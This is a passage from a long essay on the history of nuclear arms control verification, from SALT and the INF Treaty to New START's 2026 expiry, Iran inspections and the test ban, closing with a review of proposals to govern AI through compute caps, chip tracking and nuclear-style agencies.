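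By late 1969 Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for all twelve sites any time soon. They began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. Washington proposed very low limits in April 1970, and Moscow accepted the principle at once. That summer Congress began to seem more willing to pay, and the two men regretted the offer. They pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site, and later for thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos while the Soviets kept only the site at Moscow. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers.

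Laird and Packard got some of what they wanted. They preferred to keep a site and the right to test, even though this made Soviet cheating harder to detect than under a complete ban, where any test would have been a violation. Officials who shared their views also insisted on a withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegates considered unnecessary and the United States eventually used.

This account rests on American records, and nothing as detailed is available for Moscow. It explains the treaty's exceptions better than its main limits, because the Pentagon lost the argument over the number of sites.

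### From SALT II to missiles on wheels

The next treaty, SALT II, dealt with part of the MIRV problem without inspectors. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* describes the framework that Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to at Vladivostok in November 1974, which allowed each side 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads. Radars could track test flights and detect how many warheads a missile released. The negotiators therefore counted every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as carrying them, even if it actually carried only one.

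Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. Much of the Senate debate was about whether the United States could detect cheating, and the Senate never approved the treaty. Both governments still largely kept to its limits until 1986.

The Soviet Union was meanwhile deploying the SS-20, a missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres that could reach all of Western Europe. It travelled on a large vehicle and could move at night. Analysts had been able to count silos in satellite photographs because silos don't move, but if a satellite photographs ten of these vehicles on Monday and ten elsewhere on Friday, an analyst can't tell whether there are ten or twenty.

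In late 1979 the NATO allies decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from December 1983 unless talks made them unnecessary. These were 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles. Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles, a proposal known as the zero option. His negotiators also wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and its delegation walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983.

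### Two governments change their minds about inspection

The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, opposed letting inspectors see Soviet forces in Europe. He said they would notice how weak and disorganised the divisions were and "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on memoirs and Soviet papers, report that the politicians had come to think the military was hiding incompetence more than secrets an enemy could use. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, called the American demands harmless enough. Inspection would also help Gorbachev see what his own generals and arms factories were doing.

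In September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed at a European conference in Stockholm to let foreign inspectors observe its military exercises. In October, at Reykjavik, it accepted in principle on-site inspection of missiles. By 1987 its chief negotiator was boasting that Moscow would let Americans inside the missile factories, whereas Washington had asked only for inspectors at the gates.

American officials now had to consider letting Soviet inspectors into their own factories. The original demand would have entitled the inspectors to visit even a breakfast-cereal factory, so officials called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal. Time magazine reported in September 1987 that some hard-liners had supported strict demands because they believed Moscow would reject them. Once it looked as if Moscow might agree, the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies objected. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the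 thought of Soviets in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall". The military worried about stealth technology and radar as well as missiles.

There had been a warning in 1984, when the Defense Department supported unimpeded inspection of all government-owned sites for a chemical weapons treaty. The Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies replied that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept.

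In late August 1987 the American delegation reduced its demands. The government explained publicly that Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate these missiles worldwide, so there would be no legal factories or bases left to check. This was partly true, because a total ban is easier to police than a limit when finding a single missile proves cheating. But a ban doesn't help inspectors find hidden missiles, and a conservative critic at the Heritage Foundation complained that the new terms did not guarantee Soviet compliance.

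### How the inspections worked

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 2,692 missiles to be destroyed, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

The two governments first exchanged lists of every missile and launcher, with numbers, measurements and locations, and updated them every six months. Inspectors checked the lists against what they found at the bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed.

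Inspectors could also make short-notice visits. According to a Soviet officer quoted in an official inspection history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the team arrived at an agreed point of entry and had up to 24 hours to name the site it wanted to see. Its hosts then had nine hours to get it there, and it could stay for 24 hours. The host country might move a few missiles in nine hours, but it could hardly disguise a whole base.

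Inspectors could visit only places on the lists. In remarks published by the National Academies, an American inspection official stressed that he could inspect only the 133 listed sites. The United States still depended on its satellites and spies to find a missile hidden elsewhere.

The hardest case was a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, which had assembled the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two looked alike, and both left the plant in sealed canisters. An inspector who opened every canister would have learned a great deal about the SS-25. The negotiators agreed on a less revealing method:

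1. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the factory and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.
2. An X-ray machine called CargoScan measured the second stage through the canister wall. The two missiles differed there, and a narrow image was enough to tell them apart.
3. Eight times a year the inspectors could pick a canister and have it opened.

The openings alone would have been a weak check. If 80 canisters left in a year and one held an SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 10% chance of finding it. If ten held one, the chance of finding at least one would have been about two in three. Inspectors could check the rest of the canisters with the X-ray machine. The Soviet Union received the same right to monitor a plant at Magna, Utah.

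Even this limited method caused disputes. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to the way the Americans operated CargoScan and stored its tapes. They later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than agreed. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the US Secretary of State, James Baker, intervened personally, in what was apparently the highest-level complaint yet under the treaty. The two sides settled the dispute, and the Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 in May 1991.

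In the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the CIA's deputy director said that verification had to reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. Nobody claimed that it would catch every violation. A few hidden SS-20s would not have been militarily significant, because the Soviet Union already had thousands of long-range warheads and could not test or train with the hidden missiles without being noticed.

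### What START I counted

START I, which George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, extended inspection to long-range weapons. Baker points out that the superpowers had first tried inspection on missiles that mattered less. The treaty limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads, with no more than 4,900 of them on ballistic missiles.

"Accountable" means that the treaty's rules assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could choose a missile and count the re-entry vehicles on it. The hosts could cover the vehicles so that inspectors could count them without seeing how they were built. This dealt with the problem that the negotiators of 1972 had failed to solve. The two sides also agreed to exchange recordings of the signals from their missile tests and to monitor the gates of plants that made mobile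 missiles.

The real totals could exceed 6,000 because a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it might carry a dozen bombs or more. Warheads in storage did not count.

The US On-Site Inspection Agency needed many more people to prepare for START I and several other agreements. It grew to 760 staff between 1991 and 1994, according to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

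### Why 1972, and why 1987?

Nuclear parity and satellite monitoring explain the 1972 agreements well, because they allowed both sides to agree to limits without accepting inferiority or admitting inspectors. But both conditions had lasted for about fifteen years by 1987, so they cannot explain why the Soviet Union accepted inspection then and not in 1977. They did make its decision less dangerous, because the 1987 treaty did not cover most of its nuclear force.

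Maurer's argument that states use arms control to seek advantage explains why the agreements did not limit MIRVs or missile-defence research. It also explains why the United States agreed to the INF Treaty, since it gave up fewer than half as many missiles as the Soviet Union. It does not explain why the Soviet Union agreed, unless Gorbachev accepted poor terms to gain political credit at home, as some observers have argued.

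Some accounts of the INF treaty start from the fears of the early 1980s. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and weeks later a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. In November a NATO exercise, Able Archer, rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces put some aircraft in East Germany on alert. Historians disagree about how seriously Moscow expected an attack. The scare may have been one reason Reagan took a more conciliatory tone in January 1984. But the Soviet delegation had left the INF talks about two weeks after the exercise, and they did not resume in 1984. If the scare contributed to the treaty, it did so only after four years and under a new Soviet leader.

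The timing also weakens public protest as an explanation. The largest marches in Western Europe took place between 1981 and 1983, and they did not stop the American missiles from arriving. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) nevertheless credits the negotiators with responding to public anger. The best evidence of public influence comes from West Germany in August 1987, when Moscow was demanding the removal of American warheads intended for 72 old West German missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap the missiles, and *Time* reported that he would have faced sharp criticism at home if he had held up a treaty that most West Germans wanted.

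Vaynman argues that the treaty became possible when it did partly because political changes had made each side less sure of the other. In December 1986, Gorbachev's advisers tried to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal meant for American policy. On 10 September 1987, in Miami, Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and how much verification to demand.

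To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government gains 10 from a treaty if its rival complies, loses 20 if the rival cheats, and gets 0 without a treaty. It loses 3 from inspection, in money and exposed secrets, but inspection cuts the loss from cheating to 2.

| Government's estimate that its rival would cheat | Value of a treaty without inspection | Value of a treaty with inspection |
|---|---|---|
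| 90% | −17 | −3.8 |
| 50% | −5 | +1 |
| 10% | +7 | +5.8 |

A treaty with inspection is the best choice in only one of these three cases, when the odds are even. That case closely matches the INF Treaty, including its unusually heavy verification.

The theory explains the years just before less well. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and that turnover produced no treaty. Vaynman could answer that Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko were men of Brezhnev's generation, who gave Washington little reason to expect anything new. The theory also explains little about 1972, when both governments were fairly settled, though Vaynman accepts that agreements can arise in stable times.

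Gorbachev's own choices explain the most about the 1987 treaty. He accepted unequal cuts, added shorter-range missiles to the deal and overruled his generals on inspection. In February 1987 he also stopped insisting that the United States first accept limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. He needed relief from military spending, which independent scholars in the late 1980s put at 15 to 17% of Soviet national income. But his predecessors had faced much the same burden and made none of these concessions. This explanation is hard to separate from Vaynman's, because Gorbachev's concessions were a large part of why Americans came to doubt their old view of Moscow.

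The form of the inspections came from the American retreat on inspection in 1987 and from engineers who had been designing ways to monitor a factory gate since late 1983, not from Gorbachev's choices. If the engineers had waited for a Soviet leader who would accept inspection, the two governments might have had no method acceptable to both.

### How much did treaties reduce the stockpiles?

The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when SALT I was signed and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. By the mid-1990s the total was back to around 40,000, and today it is about 12,000.

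SALT did not stop the increase in warheads, because it capped launchers and left both sides free to put more warheads on them. The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy missiles but let them remove the nuclear warheads first and keep them. START I required each country to cut its accountable warheads from a little over 10,000 to 6,000. The combined cut of about 9,000 was less than a third of the fall between 1986 and the mid-1990s. The treaty took effect only in December 1994, and it did not require either country to dismantle any warheads.

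Other causes probably mattered more. The American stockpile had already shrunk from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 23,000 in 1986, with no treaty requiring it, as the military retired old weapons. In September and October 1991 Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of most of their short-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union then collapsed, and Russia could not afford to maintain what it inherited.

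The treaties may still have made these cuts easier. A government that knew how many long-range missiles the other side had could more safely retire its own weapons. The 1991 withdrawals rested only on pledges. They removed thousands of weapons from service much faster than any treaty had, but no inspector checked them, and outside experts still disagree about how many short-range warheads Russia kept.

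## 1996–2026: treaties between the nuclear powers lapse

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. By then neither country had inspected the other's missile bases for almost six years. Over the previous three decades, governments had abandoned or failed to complete most of the agreements they made around the end of the Cold War.

| Agreement | What happened to it | Reason given |
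|---|---|---|
| START II (1993) | Never took effect; Russia renounced it in June 2002 | The United States had left the ABM Treaty |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Still not in force; the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 | Senators doubted that anyone could detect very small tests; Russia wanted to match the American position |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | The United States left in June 2002 | It wanted defences against states such as Iran and North Korea |
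| START I (1991) | Expired in December 2009 | Its 15-year term ended, and New START replaced it |
| INF Treaty (1987) | The United States left in August 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile, and the treaty did not bind China |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992), a late version of Eisenhower's idea | The United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 | Washington complained of Russian limits on flights; Moscow cited the American exit |
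| New START (2010) | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 | Moscow cited the war in Ukraine; Washington wanted a treaty that included China |

### The test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. On paper it also settles the old dispute over inspection. A party can ask for a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and inspectors go if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council agree. But inspections can't begin until 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified the treaty. It is missing ratifications from China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, and any one of these nine can keep it out of force indefinitely.

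The monitoring network is running anyway. Its roughly 300 stations recorded all six North Korean tests, so there is less reason now for the doubts senators raised in 1999, at least about explosions of that size. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, but in October 2025 Donald Trump accused other countries of testing and then ordered nuclear testing to resume. An expert quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) called a return to testing "technically unnecessary" and predicted that other nuclear states would follow.

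### Leaving the ABM and INF treaties

In *No Losers*, Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the weapons that created the strongest incentive to strike first.

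The harm was less immediate than critics had predicted. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, notes that the two countries still signed the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which cut their deployed long-range warheads. She takes this as evidence that American missile defences do not drive Russian armament. But both governments wanted to retire old weapons anyway, and the treaty had no inspections of its own. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including a hypersonic glider, as his answer to American defences. He may have wanted them for other reasons too, but Russia seems to have reacted at least partly to those defences.

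The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which Washington said had a range the treaty banned. Moscow denied it. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so the charge rested on American intelligence, much of it secret. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have cheated because the military balance had shifted against it since 1987. Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries were building missiles the treaty barred Russia from having. The Trump administration made a similar complaint about China.

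### What ended with New START

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counts 328 inspections since February 2011, so both sides used their quotas almost in full until the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. They also exchanged 19,852 notifications, about six a day.

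In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that he said Russia could not admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base two months earlier, and Putin accused NATO specialists of helping. His objection was another instance of the transparency–security trade-off, although by then Russia had a large, secure second-strike force and American inspectors had been visiting its bases for decades. Putin also used the suspension to pressure Washington. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks.

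The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes what the United States no longer received:

- Twice a year, Russia had declared how many warheads it had on deployed missiles, in total and at each base.
- Up to ten times a year, inspectors had received a list of the warheads on every missile at a base, then picked one missile and counted.
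- Russia had reported changes such as a missile going into storage, which helped analysts follow small movements in the total.
- The two sides had exchanged data from some missile test flights, and a joint commission had met to deal with complaints.

The United States stopped sending its own data in response, so Russia lost the same information.

Satellites can't replace the warhead counts, and even ten counts a year gave useful protection. If Russia had secretly added warheads to one missile in twenty, counting the warheads on ten randomly chosen missiles would have had a 40% chance of catching at least one altered missile. Thirty counts over three years would have had a nearly 80% chance.

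Even without inspections, the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, though it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. It did not consider this a threat to American security. The immediate loss was therefore modest, but it will probably grow as the last declarations become older and the two countries become free to put stored warheads back on their missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned Congress that Russia could do this faster than the United States, as the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports.

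In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for one more year, without inspections. Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied (WHEE, *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*). After the treaty expired, Trump called it a "bad deal" and asked for a "modernized" one. In late September 2026 the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

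On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. In their statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Hilotin (2026) notes in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that the statement sets no deadline or format for the talks and commits nobody to a treaty.

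### Why China complicates the formula

The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 deployed on long-range missiles and bombers. China has about 600 in all, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate". China's foreign ministry responded to similar demands by saying that its forces were "not on the same level at all" and that asking China to join was neither fair nor reasonable.

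Washington and Moscow could agree on equal numbers, but no such simple rule suits three countries. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would permit China to expand its deployed force enormously, while a freeze would hold it far below the others, much as the American proposal of 1964 would have done to the Soviet Union. American officials also want to be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. Suppose the United States insists on an arsenal as large as the other two combined, and Russia then insists on the same. Writing U, R and C for the three arsenals, the two demands are

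U ≥ R + C and R ≥ U + C

Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2C, so both can be met only if China has no weapons.

The three countries could avoid this problem if each aimed for a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which doesn't require as many warheads as its rivals have. Perkovich thinks a better bargain with China might trade limits on missile defences for limits on missiles with ranges over 500 kilometres. But the small force that makes China worry about American defences also gives it more to fear from inspectors. China's build-up may eventually make it more willing to accept limits, as happened with the Soviet Union after its build-up in the 1960s, but by then China would have a much larger arsenal.

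More countries would also want to influence a settlement. Russia wants the British and French arsenals included. China's forces worry India, and India's worry Pakistan, so by Perkovich's count a full settlement would have to balance the forces of at least five governments. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War treaties to three nuclear peers.

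### Iran: from daily access to almost none

Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, accepted unusually close inspection in its 2015 agreement with six powers. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, give inspectors daily access to its main enrichment plant at Natanz, and let them monitor its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a commission could require it to grant access within 24 days, and Iran, Russia and China together did not have enough votes to block this.

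The IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to these terms when Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018. He argued that it did not last long enough and left out Iran's missiles. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran told inspectors about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. At the end of the month the agency decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons, according to a later IAEA report as published by Tabnak, an Iranian news site. An agreement signed in Cairo that September was meant to bring them back, but Iran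 ended it in November. Nuclear facilities were struck again in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026.

IAEA inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026. They have not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The last estimate of Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began. That amount would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that the agency's inability to check the stock is not evidence that Iran has diverted it.

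The bombing damaged the plants but also ended most outside verification of the material. It may make other governments warier of declaring their sites, although foreign intelligence had found both Natanz and the buried plant at Fordow before inspectors entered either.

### A ban without the nuclear powers

States without nuclear weapons responded to the lack of disarmament with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In July 2017, 122 of them voted for the text, and it took effect in January 2021. It forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined.

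Most parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had already renounced the bomb and accepted inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The new treaty requires them to keep the safeguards they have, so it adds prohibitions but little oversight. A nuclear power that joined would have to destroy its arsenal under the supervision of an international authority chosen by the parties. Supporters hope that the ban will make nuclear weapons less respectable even among countries that reject it. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed without the United States, Russia or China, has similarly damaged the reputation of countries that use these bombs. But the damage has not stopped Russia or Ukraine from using them openly.

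The NPT remains in force, but its parties have trouble agreeing on anything more. Their 2026 review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to Perry World House, the chair had cut the draft back to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus.

### Counting the agreements

Wan and colleagues sorted 128 agreements by their oversight rules, and nearly 40% had none. The agreements show the same decline. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START.

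These numbers come from a two-day research sprint that Uppsala University held in April 2026, where about 60 practitioners, researchers and students worked with an existing database. The researchers had little time to check difficult cases when assigning each agreement to one of the four levels of oversight. They counted SALT as inspected although it provided for no inspectors. The zero for the 2000s also looks doubtful, because a 2006 treaty requires five Central Asian states to accept IAEA safeguards and the Additional Protocol.

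A count also gives a minor regional agreement the same weight as START I, and some of the decline was predictable once treaties covered the main weapons. But a few corrections to the count would not remove the contrast with the 1990s.

### Is arms control available only when least needed?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail between hostile states. He reasoned that rivals arm because they have conflicting aims, so they won't give up weapons they need for those aims. In his view, they sign serious agreements only after relations have improved and the weapons matter less.

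Dodge applies this argument to a century of agreements, beginning with the naval treaties of the 1920s. She believes that American governments follow treaties strictly while adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. She rejects the assumptions that negotiating by itself improves relations and that American restraint leads others to hold back. China, for example, expanded its forces while the United States was reducing its own. She wants a group inside the American government to challenge these assumptions before any new talks.

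Perkovich replies that relations and arms control affect each other, so governments needn't be friendly before they negotiate. He cites a secret letter of January 1967 in which President Lyndon Johnson warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that without restraint both countries would incur "colossal costs" and be no safer. The letter began the process that led to SALT and the ABM Treaty. Nixon signed those agreements in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The two governments were still rivals, but they agreed because each wanted to limit a costly competition.

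Dodge's claim that Russia cheated on the INF Treaty is well supported. Her contrast between law-abiding Americans and cheating adversaries is less convincing, because the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty and the Iran agreement while Russia and Iran were complying. She also cites the growth in Soviet warheads after 1972 as evidence against arms control, but SALT allowed both countries to add warheads, and the United States was the first to put several on each missile.

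The INF Treaty fits Gray's view better, since Moscow accepted inspection only as relations were improving. New START partly supports both views. Its inspections continued until 2020, six years after Russia annexed Crimea, which is hard to explain if verified agreements work only between countries that have stopped being enemies. But they did not resume once Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the United States was arming the Ukrainians.

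## 2019–2026: proposals to govern AI on the nuclear model

While the treaties between Washington and Moscow were lapsing, people worried about AI began to propose similar ones for it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make recommendations for AI based on nuclear history, ranging from the control plans of 1946 to Cold War deterrence. Several of the proposals would put the leading countries under closer inspection than the nuclear powers have ever accepted for themselves.

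### From expert networks to caps on computing

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, made one of the earlier comparisons between military AI and nuclear weapons in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). He argued that norms against a weapon can slow its spread once institutions uphold them, and that organised groups of experts can push governments to negotiate. Neither of these depends on inspections. Maas also expected complex military AI to have accidents even with a person nominally in charge, so he put little trust in promises of human control.

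In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would eventually need a body like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most fields. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024).

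The IAEA had little to inspect until the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliged most states to admit its inspectors. An agency for AI would need a similar treaty, but OpenAI's leaders did not say which states would have to join or what would happen to those that refused.

A treaty would also need a way to catch violations. Baker took up that problem in 2023 and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had overcome. The argument covers only training runs that need thousands of specialised chips. It builds on a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published the same year in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*:

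1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps records that show an inspector how the training run produced a model with that fingerprint.
3. Inspectors track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

The aim is to let inspectors check a rule without taking the developer's data or software. The rule might be that training must stop once a model reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. But engineers still have to make the chip mechanisms secure, private and affordable. Baker considers only whether states could verify an agreement, not whether they would want one.

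Other proposals focus on the bargain between states. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's programme. As Hatz describes it, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly withhold essential inputs such as chips from states that stayed out. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would let only states with adequate domestic rules hold powerful chips, according to a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the limits of the nuclear analogy.

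Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, doubt that such a bargain is available yet. In Hatz's summary of their 2025 paper, Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The RAND researchers expect no equivalent for AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would be. Beijing would probably see a chip club led by Washington as another plan to preserve American dominance.

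*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight more recent proposals. Four would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP depending on the proposal. Two of these would also cap the speed of a computing cluster, which inspectors could check before any training began. The other four proposals concentrate on verification and leave the limit open.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets the lowest cap on training, 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also require monitoring of any training above 10²² FLOP and limit further training of existing models to 10²³. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would forbid another run of that size.

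In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can deter each other by threatening sabotage, an approach that needs no agreement between them.

| Proposal | Nuclear model | What it would bind | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maas, 2019 | Norms and expert networks | Military AI in general, with no specific rule | Nobody specified |
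| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | IAEA | Projects above a threshold of capability or computing | An international authority |
| Baker, 2023 | Safeguards and missile inspections | Training runs on thousands of specialised chips | Inspectors, with the help of mechanisms on the chips |
| O'Keefe, 2024 | Atoms for Peace | Frontier developers in member states, and exports to outsiders | Mainly national regulators |
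| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | Mutual assured destruction | Nobody by law | Each state's own intelligence services |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025 | NPT and test bans | All training above 10²⁴ FLOP | A technical body set up under the treaty |

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their idea "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state seemed close to dominating the others through superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Because every government would expect this, none would try to gain such dominance.

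The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, but a government whose training run is wrecked loses only the run and can try again. Suppose success would be worth 100 times the cost of an attempt, and rivals stop each attempt with probability q. An attempt is worthwhile if (1 − q) × 100 is greater than 1, so to deter it, rivals would have to stop more than 99 attempts in 100. The risk of a wider war would further discourage attempts, but it would also make rivals more reluctant to carry out their threat to wreck the run.

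In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth thinks AI is too unstable for the kind of stable deterrence that developed during the Cold War. He prefers Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies standing in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither wants to strike one, and the danger is that one enemy provokes or misjudges the other.

Preventive strikes on nuclear plants are probably a closer precedent than mutual destruction. Israel's attack on Syria's reactor seems to have worked, but its attack on Iraq's led Iraq to hide its programme. A government that feared sabotage might likewise hide its data centres. Its rivals would then have to find them, as treaty inspectors would, but without any right of access.

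### How far chips resemble fissile material

Most of the other proposals assume that chips can give AI inspectors something physical to track, as enriched uranium and plutonium do for nuclear inspectors. The comparison holds better at some steps than at others.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They accept that the production of advanced chips is concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates the making of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up in time.

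Some writers contrast AI with nuclear technology, which they say depends on finite raw materials found in few places. Leslie Groves made the same mistake in the 1940s, when he thought uranium ore was scarce. The real bottleneck was enrichment and reprocessing, and even that did not stop Pakistan from building a bomb. By comparison, chip production is a fairly good chokepoint for AI, though it may not last.

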